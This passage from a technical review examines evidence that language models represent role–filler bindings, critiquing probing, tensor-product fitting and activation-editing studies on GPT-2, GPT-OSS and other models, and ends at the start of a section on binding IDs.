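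Inside the MLPs, the activity for a fact was far from the activity for its reverse. In decoder models, a linear classifier could not distinguish fact-reverse pairs from pairs of unrelated facts by the difference in their activity. Coda-Forno and colleagues conclude that the models probably store the two directions as separate entries. But they tested for a constant offset between the directions, and a relation that works by matrix multiplication need not have one. Fitting a matrix to forward facts and applying its transpose to reversed questions would test prediction 5 more directly in these models.

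## Reading bound pairs from weights and activations

Two groups have explicitly looked for VSA structure in pretrained models, one in the weights of GPT-2 and the other in the activations of six language models. Both mostly observed patterns in the models rather than changing the models and measuring the effect. The strength of their evidence therefore depends on how often the same patterns would appear without any binding.

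### Neurons as sums of word vectors

In *GPT-2 Through the Lens of Vector Symbolic Architectures*, Knittel, Gangavarapu and colleagues (2024) studied GPT-2 small, a 2019 model with 768 dimensions and 12 layers. They first checked whether its vectors are nearly orthogonal by multiplying several of its matrices by their own transposes. Each entry of the result is the inner product of two vectors from the matrix, so if the vectors are nearly orthogonal, the diagonal entries are large and the rest are small. The word embeddings, attention matrices and MLP output vectors all showed this pattern, although some related tokens, such as different versions of "the", had similar embeddings.

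Random vectors in 768 dimensions are also nearly orthogonal, since their cosines have a standard deviation of only 0.036. GPT-2's weights started out random, so its matrices would have passed the check before training. The check also compares vectors only within one matrix. Wang compared what different heads write and read, in models that included GPT-2 models, and found overlaps far from random.

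The main experiment tested whether neurons detect bundles of words. If they do, a neuron's input weights should resemble a sum of word vectors. Knittel and colleagues searched for such sums as follows:

1. For each token, find the neurons whose input weights are most similar to its embedding. This gives each neuron a list of candidate tokens.
2. Go down a neuron's list, starting with the most similar token, and add a token to the sum if this raises the sum's cosine with the neuron's weights.
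3. Drop tokens whose own cosine with the weights is below 0.05. Also drop those below 0.1, unless they raised the sum's cosine by more than 0.04.

The sums are unweighted because, as Knittel and colleagues point out, a weighted sum of enough nearly orthogonal vectors can match anything.

In the first layer, the cosine was at least 0.5 for more than 80% of neurons. For later layers, the researchers also allowed the output vectors of attention layers and MLP neurons as candidates, and the cosine then reached 0.3 for 30–50% of neurons in the middle layers. Most of these sums had up to 40 vectors. A cosine of 0.5 means that the sum accounts for a quarter of the squared length of the neuron's weight vector, and one of 0.3 means it accounts for 9%.

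Knittel and colleagues report no random baseline, but a rough one is easy to calculate. Take a random direction in 768 dimensions and about 50,000 random token vectors, which is roughly the size of GPT-2's vocabulary. If the k best-matching tokens have an average cosine of c with that direction, the cosine of their sum is about

k c / √(k + k(k − 1)c²)

| Tokens in the sum (k) | Average cosine of each (c) | Cosine of the sum |
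|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.14 | 0.3 |
| 20 | 0.13 | 0.5 |
| 40 | 0.12 | 0.6 |

A cosine of 0.5 is about what one would get by picking the best 20 tokens for a neuron with random weights. The thresholds would not prevent this, because about 140 tokens would exceed 0.1 by chance.

The real baseline could be higher or lower, since GPT-2's embeddings are not random and each neuron had a limited list of candidates. Oddly, most neurons in the middle layers did not reach 0.3, although a random vector should reach it with five tokens. Either the search was much stricter than the one assumed in the calculation, or these neurons match the candidates less well than random vectors would. Running the same search on random weights would show which explanation is right.

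The contents of the sums are better evidence than the cosines. One first-layer neuron, with a cosine of 0.69, matched a long list of first names, including Chris, Kevin and Jeff. Another matched words related to maintaining something. The list for a third was more mixed and included CNN, NBC, "Cold", "lying" and "TRUMP". But related tokens have similar embeddings, so even a random direction would tend to pick out some related words.

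Readable features can also appear in untrained networks. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models with randomised weights. In many settings, the resulting features scored about as well for interpretability as those from trained models, although they tended to respond to only one or a few tokens.

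A few of Knittel and colleagues' findings are well beyond chance. The input weights of one second-layer neuron had a cosine of 0.91 with a combination of two output vectors from the first layer, both with a negative sign. The best two of 50,000 random vectors would reach only about 0.2. In another case, forcing a neuron's output to zero made the model less likely to continue "In relation" with "to", but had no such effect on "I was listening". These are individual examples, though, and Knittel and colleagues call their findings preliminary.

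In *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space*, Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026) ran a more demanding test on Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2. They split each neuron's weights into directions that strongly favour a few tokens. A language model then described each direction and wrote texts to match. For 46–71% of directions, depending on the layer, these texts activated the neuron significantly more than neutral texts did, compared with 17–25% for a random baseline. A simpler method, which repeatedly took the top tokens for a neuron, did no better than chance on Gemma 2. That method is fairly similar to Knittel and colleagues' search, so long lists of matching tokens may be a poor guide to what a neuron does.

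Even a perfect result would mostly have supported bundling, because a neuron whose weights are a sum of first-name vectors responds to any of those names, whether the person is chasing or being chased. Knittel and colleagues base their case for binding mainly on the resemblance between attention and matrix binding, and on near-orthogonality, which random matrices also have.

### The Hyperdimensional Probe

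Bronzini, Nicolini and colleagues (2025), in *Hyperdimensional Probe*, looked for bound pairs directly. They used 114,099 analogies from 52 domains, including currencies, capitals, verb forms and arithmetic. A typical one is "Denmark : krone = Mexico : peso". The method has four steps:

1. Give a language model the analogy without its last word, and record the residual stream at the final colon in every layer from the middle to the top.
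2. Group the vectors from these layers into five clusters, average each cluster and add up the averages. This reduces up to 33 vectors to one.
3. Feed that vector to an encoder trained to output a code of 4,096 numbers. The target is denmark ∘ krone + mexico ∘ peso, where each word has its own vector of +1s and −1s, and every number in the sum is rounded to +1 or −1.
4. Multiply the encoder's output by the vector for Mexico and find the closest match in the vocabulary, which should be peso.

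The encoder is an MLP with 55 to 71 million parameters, and each language model needs its own. The six models ranged from GPT-2 medium (355 million parameters) to Llama 4 Scout (109 billion). For the main test, Bronzini and colleagues reworded the analogies as "Denmark is to krone as Mexico is to" and read the vectors at the last "to".

The probe's top answer was the missing word in 83% of cases on average, ranging from 69% for GPT-2 to 89% for Llama 3.1. In 76% of cases it recovered exactly the key and the target, such as Mexico and peso, and in 12% it found no concepts. Bronzini and colleagues compared the probe with the *logit lens*, which applies the unembedding to vectors from earlier layers, and with a sparse autoencoder, whose features they named by the tokens each one promotes.

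| Method | Trained on the missing words? | Missing word found, average |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own top prediction | no | 35% |
| Logit lens | no | 54% |
| Sparse autoencoder, 10 strongest features | no | 46% |
| Sparse autoencoder, 100 strongest features | no | 82% |
| Hyperdimensional Probe | yes | 83% |

The logit lens found no relevant concepts for 30% of the analogies, and in 57% of these cases the probe still found the key and the target. For example, when OLMo-2 had to complete "king is to queen as son is to", "daughter" was its 37th most likely next token, but the probe returned "son" and "daughter".

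The table shows the benefit of supervision more than that of binding, because only the probe learned from examples with the right answers. A fairer comparison would use an encoder of the same size, trained on the same data to output a separate code for each word or an arbitrary code for each pair. If that encoder did equally well, the probe's success would not depend on the VSA format. Bronzini and colleagues say that comparisons with supervised non-VSA probes would require fundamentally different approaches.

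### Where the binding comes from

The encoder's output has the form of a VSA record because its training rewarded that form. Whether the language model's own vector has anything like that structure is a separate matter. At least three kinds of vector would let a flexible encoder produce mexico ∘ peso:

| What the model's vector contains | What the encoder has to do |
|---|---|
| A bound pair of Mexico and peso | Translate it into the new code |
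| Mexico and peso, but no link between them | Bind them itself |
| Mexico and the topic of currencies, but not peso | Remember that Mexico's currency is the peso |

In the second case, the encoder must also determine that peso goes with Mexico rather than Denmark. This is easy because the pairings never change, so an encoder trained on enough examples can recover them from the four words without their order. The test therefore does not address the original binding problem. Prompts with invented pairings would address it. For example, some could state that Ana has the key and Ben has the map, and others the reverse, with the encoder tested on people and objects that had never appeared together in its training data.

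The third case is a serious possibility because the reworded test reused the pairs from training. Bronzini and colleagues write that the probe can't extract concepts it has never encountered. They also found that it sometimes returned a word linked to the key in a different domain, which would be like returning Mexico's capital instead of its currency. They attribute these errors, which occurred in only about 2% of cases, to memorised associations. But that figure leaves out any cases where the encoder had memorised the right association, because those answers would look correct.

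This makes some of the most interesting results ambiguous. For nearly half the analogies, the correct word was not among Llama 4's five most likely next tokens, yet the probe found the key and the target in 70% of these cases. The model may have represented the answer without outputting it. Its most common output was a blank space, which suggests a problem with the prompt's format. Alternatively, the encoder may have supplied an answer that the model did not represent.

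The probe found no concepts in 89.5% of arithmetic analogies, such as "80 is to 160 as 98 is to", averaged over Llama 4 and OLMo-2, compared with 5.3% for factual knowledge. Bronzini and colleagues suggest that arithmetic analogies require more abstract reasoning and are rare in training data. Another possible reason is the encoder's own training, which included only 29 examples of cubes and 77 of square roots, compared with about 10,000 for many of the word domains. The number of examples can't be the whole explanation, because doubling had 2,918 and currencies had a similar 2,983. But an encoder that memorises pairs needs repeated examples of each one, and doubling can involve many more different pairs than currencies do. If that is the reason, the missing concepts reflect a limit of the encoder rather than how language models represent numbers.

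The encoder's size makes memorisation easier. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) trained probes to read parts of speech from the vectors of ELMo, an early language model. They then assigned each word a random part of speech, the same wherever the word appeared, and retrained the probes. A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real labels and 71.2% on the random ones. An MLP probe scored 97.3% and 92.8%, so it could learn arbitrary labels almost as well as real ones. Dropout, which Bronzini and colleagues' encoder also uses, did not reliably reduce this memorisation.

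If the map can be arbitrarily complex, one can find almost any structure in almost any network. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that, under fairly weak assumptions, nonlinear maps can match any neural network to any algorithm. They also perfectly matched randomly initialised language models to an algorithm for a task that those models could not do. They used their maps to intervene on networks rather than to decode from them, but the same caution applies to a large encoder that outputs VSA codes.

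Another problem is that Bronzini and colleagues appear to use the correct answer when choosing the word to unbind with. They try several words from the prompt and combinations of them, then pick the best by comparing the results with the prompt's words and the target. This probably matters less than it seems to. With 4,096 dimensions, chance similarities have a standard deviation of about 0.016, and a match has to exceed 0.1, so trying a few candidates would almost never produce a match by luck. The chosen word was also the key, the natural choice, in 80% of cases, and always unbinding with the key should still find the target about 76% of the time.

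Finally, the encoder's input vector blends half of the language model's layers, so it never occurs in the model itself. Even if this vector contained a bound pair, the result would not show which layer formed the pair or whether a later layer could use it.

### The controls and the steering test

Bronzini and colleagues ran two controls on Llama 3.1. When they gave the trained probe randomly permuted activations, it found the target 8% of the time, compared with 89% normally. When they tried to extract concepts unrelated to the prompt, the success rate was 10%. These controls show that the probe needs the right activations and does not produce plausible answers regardless of its input. They do not show how much of the answer the encoder itself computes, because a lookup table that turned "Mexico" and "currency" into "peso" would also fail if its input were scrambled.

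The encoder's raw scores need a baseline as well. On average it got 93% of the signs in the code right, and its output had a cosine of 0.88 with the target. But when two random vectors of +1s and −1s are added, a quarter of the entries are +2, a quarter are −2 and half are 0. If the zeros are rounded to −1, three quarters of the target's entries are −1. An encoder that always output −1 would get 75% of the signs right, with a cosine of 0.5. Bronzini and colleagues' null model, which used permuted activations and gave nearly constant outputs, had exactly these scores.

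They describe their controls as the kind that Hewitt and Liang proposed, but Hewitt and Liang changed the labels and retrained the probe. The equivalent here would be to give each key a random partner, such as "queen" for Mexico, and train a new encoder. If it retrieved "queen" from the reworded prompts nearly as often as the original encoder retrieved "peso", memorisation would be enough to explain the retrieval. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) is a recent example of such a control, comparing each probe with one of the same design trained on altered labels.

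A low control score would be good evidence that the activations contain the answers, but a high score would not prove that the original encoder had memorised them, since an encoder able to memorise the answers might still have read them from the activations. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) also questions the assumption that success on random labels reflects only the probe.

Bronzini and colleagues acknowledge that their encoder works in only one direction and so can't provide causal evidence. In an appendix they describe preliminary experiments with a version that also has a decoder. They trained it to turn a sentence's vector into a code for its language and back again, and used the decoder to get a direction for each language in the model's own space. To steer the text from French to Spanish, they removed the French direction from the model's hidden vectors and added the Spanish one:

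h ← h − (h · v_French) v_French + α v_Spanish

Here both v vectors have length 1, α sets the strength of the change, and the Spanish vector is first made orthogonal to the French one. The success rate ranged from 20% to 96% across language pairs and averaged about 64%. In one example, a French sentence fragment about Utah led to a Spanish sentence about a village on the Costa del Sol.

The model responds to these directions. But the experiment moves only one concept and involves no binding, and the plain linear representation hypothesis predicts the same result. To support binding, an edit would have to replace mexico ∘ peso with mexico ∘ euro without changing Denmark's currency (prediction 2).

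The probe's other main application also uses no binding. Bronzini and colleagues trained encoders to turn questions into plain sums of concepts, such as name + ship + napoleon, and applied them to Llama 3.1 and GPT-2 before and after each model answered. When Llama answered wrongly, the concepts found afterwards were 8% less similar to those in the question, compared with 4.8% less over all answers. They suggest that the model may have lost its focus on the question. This comparison could help diagnose errors, but it is evidence only about which concepts are present, not about how they are bound together.

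### What decoding can establish

If a probe recovers "peso" and the encoder could not have memorised it, the activations must contain enough information to identify the peso. This is particularly useful to know when the model gives a different answer. But it doesn't show that the model stores Mexico and peso as a bound pair, or that its later layers could unbind one.

The usefulness of a VSA code also doesn't show that a model already has one. In *Improving Rule-based Reasoning in LLMs using Neurosymbolic Representations*, Dhanraj and Eliasmith convert a model's hidden states into symbolic vectors, solve the problem in that form, and merge the decoded result back into the hidden state. This considerably improves numerical reasoning, but they supply the symbolic format.

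A successful readout is more informative when the probe can fit only one kind of structure. Lee and colleagues' probe for Othello could fit only a tensor product, so its success depended on the model representing board states in roughly that form.

One can also run probing in reverse and predict activations from concepts. *Beyond Decodability* (Shen, Bentum and colleagues, 2026) does this with linguistic features, partly because correlations between features can distort ordinary probing. For binding, the corresponding test is to build an activation from roles and fillers, substitute it for the original in the network, and check whether the output stays the same.

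## Replacing activations with a role–filler formula

A method called DISCOVER carries out this test. McCoy and colleagues describe three steps:

1. Choose a set of fillers and roles. For the list Q M Z, the fillers could be the three letters and the roles "first", "second" and "third".
2. Run the network on many inputs, record the vectors h that it produces, and fit the formula

   h ≈ W(f₁ ⊗ r₁ + f₂ ⊗ r₂ + …) + b

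   by adjusting the filler vectors, the role vectors, W and b to make the squared error as small as possible.
3. For new inputs, calculate the vector from the formula, put it in place of the network's own vector, and let the rest of the network run. The score is the share of inputs for which the output is completely correct.

In the last step, the formula's only input is a list of fillers and their roles, and the later layers were never trained on its output. This avoids the main concern with the Hyperdimensional Probe, which is that its large encoder could have done the binding itself.

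### Recurrent networks

The method began with recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time and compress it into a single vector. McCoy, Linzen and colleagues (2018), in *RNNs implicitly implement tensor-product representations*, trained such networks on lists of up to six digits. They trained a second recurrent network to produce the output from the compressed vector. The table shows how often networks that read and wrote in one direction produced the right output when a vector computed from the formula replaced the original.

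| Task | Position from the left | Position from the right | Both positions | Same role for all digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the list | 0.87 | 0.11 | 0.99 | 0.00 |
| Reverse it | 0.06 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Alternate between its two ends | 0.27 | 0.18 | 0.99 | 0.00 |
| Sort it | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.89 |

The best roles depend on the task. For sorting, which doesn't require the original order, a formula that ignores order does nearly as well as the others. None of the six role schemes tried fit the networks that read and wrote in both directions, although these networks also copied less accurately, at 83%.

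The same paper examined four sentence encoders of the time. On most tests, a formula that gave every word the same role approximated the encoders about as well as formulas with roles based on position or syntax. The researchers suggested that recurrent networks learn structured representations only when their training task requires them.

### Period tokens in seven language models

A transformer has a vector at every token, so each vector may not need to hold more than one word. McCoy and colleagues therefore looked at the period at the end of a sentence, where a language model has already processed the whole sentence. They used seven models, including Gemma 3, Llama 3.1, GPT-2 XL and GPT-OSS.

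They first trained a small transformer to read the period's vector and reproduce the preceding text word for word. It always succeeded on sentences like "The spy helped the poet". Its accuracy was typically above 85% for lists of three to five nouns, and above 50% for more complex sentences. They then fitted the formula and gave the vectors it produced to the same transformer.

For the simple sentences, the reader's output was again always correct when the roles were subject, verb and object. For lists, the formula worked about as well as the real vectors when the roles were positions counted from both ends. This scheme has only 12 roles, but it worked clearly better than one with 301 roles in which each word's role was the word before it. For complex sentences, positions also worked better than syntactic roles, even when the reader had to output a parse tree.

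For complex sentences, the reader often did better with the formula's vectors than with the model's own. It reproduced 71% of the sentences from GPT-OSS's middle-layer vectors, compared with 96% from the formula's. McCoy and colleagues conclude that the real vectors have an approximate role–filler structure and that the formula gives a noise-free version of it. But the formula also has an unfair advantage, because it always receives the right words in the right order. If information about an adjective is missing from GPT-OSS's vector by the end of the sentence, the formula's vector still includes it. The result shows that the reader relies on the part of the vector that the formula captures, but it doesn't show how well GPT-OSS retains the sentence.

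It also leaves open whether the language models use these vectors, since the reader was a separate network.

### Six tasks in GPT-OSS

To test that, McCoy and colleagues replaced activations in GPT-OSS, an open-weight OpenAI model with 20 billion parameters, with the formula's vectors. The tasks were to solve arithmetic problems such as 7 + −6 * 3, draw conclusions from syllogisms, predict the output of short Python programs, and rewrite sentences in the passive, in the present tense or as questions. Without the replacement, the model's accuracy was 76% on syllogisms, 94% on passives and over 96% on the rest.

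They replaced the vectors in all 25 layers, at every position in the part of the prompt that varied. GPT-OSS then generated its answer from these replacements. The project took about 3,000 GPU-hours.

The roles were more complicated than before, because each position might hold information about its own word and all the earlier ones. Each role therefore specified both the word's own position and the position where information about it was stored. In "The spy helped the poet", the vector at "poet" would include "spy" in the role "subject noun, stored at the object noun".

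With these roles, accuracy was at most 2.36 percentage points below the model's own. Role schemes in which each vector held only its own word did worse, so the traces of earlier words seem to matter.

The gap was largest in arithmetic, but even there it was surprisingly small. The formula adds separate contributions from each number and symbol, and has no term for an intermediate result such as −6 × 3. GPT-OSS must be able to answer without one, presumably by multiplying while it writes the answer, at positions where its own vectors were not replaced. The experiment therefore shows what the model needs from the prompt's vectors, which may be less than they normally contain.

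### Editing one pair at a time

Prediction 2 was that subtracting one bound pair and adding another changes only that pair. To turn Q M Z into Q M U, one would calculate

h(Q M U) ≈ h(Q M Z) − W(f_Z ⊗ r₃) + W(f_U ⊗ r₃)

Nearly every number in the vector changes, but by an amount known in advance. The method needs no second run, unlike activation patching, which copies a vector from a run on another prompt.

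McCoy and colleagues tried 31 kinds of edit in GPT-OSS, with 100 examples of each. The output changed as intended in 90.3% of cases. Replacing a number in an arithmetic problem worked 97.8% of the time, and changing which Python function the program called worked 95% of the time.

Other edits kept the word and changed its role. One edit to the activations for "The economists stopped the polite tourists" subtracted "polite" as an adjective of the object and added it as an adjective of the subject. GPT-OSS then answered as if the sentence were "The polite economists stopped the tourists". In the present-tense task, moving an adjective this way worked 98.0% of the time, moving a relative clause 95.8% and moving a prepositional phrase 89.2%. GPT-OSS uses rotary position encoding, which adds no position vectors to the residual stream, so the model must have learned the information these edits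 change.

The edits covered every position that should hold a trace of the word. When the researchers edited only the word's own position, replacing a word still worked almost as well, but moving one worked much less often. The model therefore seems to store a word's identity mostly at the word's own position and to spread information about its place in the structure over later positions. This may help explain a negative result from Dawlah and colleagues. They pushed the vector at a single position in one layer along a direction meant to change a person's role from acted upon to acting. The push changed who filled which role no more than control pushes of the same size did.

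One might suspect that the adjective edits only change word order. McCoy and colleagues tested this with pairs of sentences such as

- The dancer behind the popular tutor recognizes the librarian.
- The dancer recognizes the popular tutor behind the librarian.

Both edits move "popular" from the fifth word to the eighth, but one moves the adjective to the object and the other moves it away from the object. If only order mattered, the two edits would be interchangeable. Across eight sets of sentences, edits worked 94–100% of the time on the sentence they were made for. When the researchers swapped them, 12 of the 16 combinations worked at most 7% of the time. The other four, all with relative clauses, worked 38–61% of the time, so order may play some part there.

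These edits support prediction 2 and count against its rival, lookup by nonlinear units.

### Four methods from one formula

Zhang and McCoy derive several standard interpretability methods from the same formula. Their main examples are sentences such as "the actor will see the chef", built from 77 occupations and 5 verbs. The formula explained 90–94% of the variance (R²) in the vectors of three embedding models, which are trained to summarise a text in one vector. In three language models, it explained 64–74% of the variance in the vectors at the period.

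The linear probe shows how the derivations work. Let E be the sum of the three bound pairs,

E = f_subj r_subjᵀ + f_verb r_verbᵀ + f_obj r_objᵀ

and let vec(E) be the same numbers written as one long vector, so that h = W vec(E) + b. To find the subject from h:

1. **Undo the linear map.** Calculate W⁺(h − b) ≈ vec(E), where W⁺ is the pseudoinverse of W, the closest substitute for an inverse when a matrix has none.
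2. **Unbind.** Multiply E by a vector u whose inner product is 1 with r_subj and 0 with the other roles. As in Smolensky's scheme, E u = f_subj.
3. **Compare.** Take the inner product of the result with the vector of every word in the vocabulary. If these vectors are the rows of a matrix F, the scores are F E u.

Every step is linear, so the three combine into one matrix and one offset:

W_probe = F (uᵀ ⊗ I) W⁺ and b_probe = −W_probe b

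where (uᵀ ⊗ I) performs the unbinding on the long vector. This is a linear probe, but its weights come from the formula instead of from training on labelled examples. Changing u turns a subject probe into an object probe.

In Qwen3-8B, the calculated probe identified the subject correctly 99.7% of the time, compared with 99.9% for a trained probe. The gap was larger in the embedding model ModernBERT, where the calculated probe scored 89.6% and the trained one 99.3%. Undoing W is the weak step, because W often turns a long list of numbers into a shorter one, such as 4,096 numbers into 256 in the recurrent networks. Zhang and McCoy used a pseudoinverse that dampens unreliable directions, and they set the amount of damping using a batch of activations whose words they knew.

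Analogies follow from subtraction, as shown earlier for sequences of numbers. A sparse autoencoder with one feature per word and role has 159 features, and each feature's detector is one row of a probe like the one above.

The closest agreement was in activation patching. The prompts described an event and then repeated it in the passive, as in "the linguist will see the student. the student will be seen by the", and the model had to supply the first sentence's subject. Ordinary patching copied a vector from a prompt with a different subject. Zhang and McCoy instead calculated the vector by adding the difference that the formula predicts between the two subjects. They measured how far each method restored the other prompt's answer, in every layer and at 14 positions. The two methods' scores correlated at 0.9998 or higher in OLMo-2-13B, Qwen3-8B and GPT-OSS.

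This is much better than the formula's fit to the same three models' period vectors would suggest. One reason is that the formula only has to predict the difference between two nearly identical prompts, and the model supplies the rest of the vector. Another is that the pattern is simple, with patching mattering mainly at the subject in early layers and at the last token in late layers. Places where neither method had an effect also count as agreement.

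### Counting parameters

None of these results shows that the network uses the same vector for "spy" as a subject and as an object, because the formula is flexible enough to do without shared vectors. Suppose that every word has its own coordinate, so its filler vector is a single 1 with zeros elsewhere, and that every role does too. Then f ⊗ r is a matrix with a single 1, in a different place for each pair. Multiplying by W picks out one column of W, and training can set that column to anything. The formula becomes a list of unrelated vectors, one for each word in each slot:

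h ≈ b + t(spy, subject) + t(helped, verb) + t(poet, object)

McCoy and colleagues point out that the same is possible with any linearly independent filler and role vectors. This only requires at least as many filler dimensions as words and at least as many role dimensions as roles.

Many of the fits meet this condition:

| Experiment | Words | Filler dimensions | Roles | Role dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
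| Period after a simple sentence | 96 | 100 | 3 | 100 |
| Period after a list | 300 | 300 | 12 | 100 |
| Zhang and McCoy, language models' period vectors | 82 | 256 | 3 | 4 |

For the simple sentences, a plain list of atomic vectors would need 176 vectors, one for each of the 80 subjects, 16 verbs and 80 objects. Vectors in GPT-OSS have 2,880 components, so the list would contain about half a million numbers. The matrix W alone has 28.8 million, so the formula has more than 50 times as many parameters as the list it is supposed to improve on.

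Lee and colleagues had the same problem with Othello. When their probe had 64 role dimensions for the 64 squares, its directions matched those of the separate linear probes almost perfectly, and they describe it as a simple reparameterisation.

Zhang and McCoy's derivations also work if each word in each slot has its own atomic vector as a column of W. The pseudoinverse can still separate the columns, and the calculated probe detects which ones are present. Edits also work, for the same reason that analogies do. Success at probing, patching or editing familiar pairs therefore doesn't show that the pairs share parts.

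A good fit does show additivity. The simple sentence template has 80 × 16 × 80 = 102,400 possible sentences, and 176 vectors plus an offset would describe their period vectors well enough for the reader. A network could easily have failed this test, for example by giving "spy helped poet" a vector unrelated to its vectors for other sentences about spies.

This objection only partly applies to the six GPT-OSS tasks. Each task had between 185 and 3,771 roles, but the role vectors had only 50 dimensions. The formula could not treat all the roles as independent, so some sharing was unavoidable.

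### Pairs left out of the fit

A better test is to fit the formula without certain pairs and see whether it can predict them. Consider two imaginary networks that encode a pair of letters by adding a vector for each:

| Letter | Network 1, first place | Network 1, second place | Network 2, first place | Network 2, second place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (1, 0) | (0, 3) |
| B | (2, 0) | (0, 2) | (2, 0) | (0, 1) |
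| C | (3, 0) | (0, 3) | (3, 0) | (0, 2) |

Both encodings identify every pair of letters, and the formula can fit both perfectly. The networks differ if the data for the fit never include C in second place. In network 1, moving A or B to second place moves its number to the other coordinate, so we can correctly predict that C becomes (0, 3). Network 2 has no such rule, so we can't infer from the other five vectors that C becomes (0, 2).

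McCoy and colleagues ran a control experiment with two encoders, one a true TPR and the other assigning an unrelated random vector to each pair of letter and position. Decoders learned to copy lists from both encoders with over 99% accuracy. DISCOVER approximated both encoders well on familiar pairs, but on withheld pairs it worked for the TPR and failed completely for the random vectors. This confirms that the ordinary fits are ambiguous and that the withheld-pair test can resolve the ambiguity.

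The formula can fit the data with or without a shared rule. To favour a shared rule, McCoy and colleagues added a penalty that pushes unneeded dimensions of the filler and role vectors towards zero. They chose the penalty's strength using some of the withheld pairs and ran the final tests on others.

They compared the results with a demanding baseline. Suppose that n words in a list are in withheld places, and that the vector somehow reveals which words are present and which places the familiar pairs fill. One could then put the remaining n words into the remaining n places at random, and would be right once in n! attempts. The table gives accuracies on the pairs used to choose the penalty:

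| Vectors | Withheld pairs per example | Baseline | Without penalty | With penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Period, Gemma 3 | 5 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.86 |
| Period, Llama 3.1 | 5 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.90 |
| Period, OLMo 2 | 5 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.86 |
| GPT-OSS, arithmetic | 2 | 0.50 | 0.08 | 0.43 |
| GPT-OSS, syllogisms | 2 | 0.50 | 0.79 | 0.94 |
| GPT-OSS, Python programs | 2 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| GPT-OSS, each of the three sentence tasks | 2 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

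In the final tests, the formula also performed far above the baseline for the middle layers of all seven language models, and for every GPT-OSS task except arithmetic. Arithmetic may be harder because there are only ten digits, and the researchers withheld three of them from each place. That left few examples for working out how a place affects a number.

The zeros for the period vectors are expected given the parameter count. Those formulas had enough dimensions to treat every pair separately, and without a penalty they failed on new pairs even though a shared rule existed. In most of the GPT-OSS tasks, where the formula had too few dimensions to treat every role separately, it worked on new pairs even without a penalty.

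The period results are strong evidence for prediction 1, that the vector of an unseen pair follows from the vectors of its parts. A list of unrelated vectors can't explain these results. A simple sum of word and role vectors can't either, because spy + subject + poet + object doesn't show whether the spy or the poet is the subject.

For GPT-OSS, such a sum might be enough. Each word has its own position, so the vector at "spy" could be spy + subject, without multiplication. The formula covers this case, because if every filler and role vector has an extra component that is always 1, their tensor product contains the original f and r among its entries, and W can select and add them. Attention can also tell positions apart through the rotary encoding, whatever the vectors contain. The formula could therefore work for a familiar word in a new place even if the activations contain no binding.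 The need to edit later positions when moving a word suggests that the representation is more than a sum, but the withheld-pair test doesn't show this.

The period vectors give better evidence of binding than the GPT-OSS vectors, but only a separately trained reader has been shown to use them. In GPT-OSS, the language model itself uses the vectors.

Zhang and McCoy also withheld pairs, apparently with little effect on the results. In recurrent networks, the output was right for 94% of sequences with at least one withheld pair. That figure is harder to interpret because the demanding baseline equals 1 when only one pair is missing. For the embedding models, R² fell only from 0.97 to 0.95, but at least one of the three pairs in each sentence was familiar.

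The test is also limited because the researchers withheld pairs from the formula but not from the network. The network may be unable to apply the common rule to a pair that was not in its training data, and McCoy and colleagues point out that neural networks are often poor at such generalisation. In one earlier study, networks trained on sentences with "hedgehog" only as a subject often made errors when it was an object. Training could arrange the vectors of familiar pairs to fit the rule without giving the network a way to construct vectors for new pairs. In word embeddings, for example, the vector for "queen" may be close to king − man + woman, but if "queen" had never appeared in the training data, training would not have moved its vector there.

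### Tensor products or matrices

As noted earlier, a good fit doesn't reveal which kind of binding a network uses. To see how close tensor and matrix binding are, divide W into blocks W₁, W₂ and so on, one for each component of the role vector. Then

W(f ⊗ r) = (r₁W₁ + r₂W₂ + …) f = Mᵣ f

The sum in brackets is a matrix that depends only on the role, so the formula is also matrix binding. If there are at least as many role dimensions as roles, Mᵣ can be a completely different matrix for each role, and no measurement of h could distinguish a tensor product followed by W from a set of role matrices. If there are fewer dimensions, the role matrices must be mixtures of a smaller set of basic matrices.

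McCoy and colleagues accept this. Their hypothesis is that networks combine roles and fillers by multiplication and then add the results, as all VSAs do. They say they are not claiming that a network computes tensor products. For a transformer, matrix binding is the more natural description, given how attention heads work.

### Who supplies the roles

McCoy and colleagues describe DISCOVER as replacing the network's whole process for producing representations with a single equation. But the equation needs a list of roles, which are assigned by programs that researchers wrote. For the sentence tasks, the program has to determine that "polite" belongs to the object. In arithmetic, a number's role records whether it is negative and which operators have appeared so far. GPT-OSS has to do this part of the work itself, whereas the equation is applied only after a program has done it.

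More detailed roles also make the formula more flexible. If a word's role were the entire text before it, the formula could fit almost anything. Having more roles does not explain all the results, since 12 position roles worked better than 301 preceding-word roles in the period experiment. For syllogisms in GPT-OSS, the best scheme also had fewer roles than its main alternative, 1,772 against 1,956. But in the other five tasks, the best scheme had more.

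A successful scheme may also contain distinctions that the network doesn't make. If a network tracks only positions from the left, a formula that counts from both ends will still fit, because it can give the same vector to all roles with the same left position. McCoy and colleagues used the same roles for every layer of GPT-OSS, although they think layers probably differ in what they encode. Finding the minimal scheme would require removing distinctions until the output got worse, which they leave for later work. They also mention earlier research on recurrent networks in which the method learned the roles itself.

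In the code task, one role is "second element of the list y". This role already links the letter to its variable, but GPT-OSS has to establish that link from the text. Researchers studying *binding IDs*, the marks that models may use to connect an entity with its attributes, are trying to explain how models do this.

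## How models match entities with attributes in a prompt

To answer the prompt "Ann lives in Paris. Bob lives in Rome. Where does Bob live?", a model must link "Rome" with "Bob" rather than "Ann".

### Binding IDs

Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, proposed that the model adds matching tags to the two members of a pair. They call these tags *binding IDs*. If e is the entity in pair k and a is its attribute, the vectors at the two words are

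Z(e) = f_E(e) + b_E(k)

Z(a) = f_A(a) + b_A(k)

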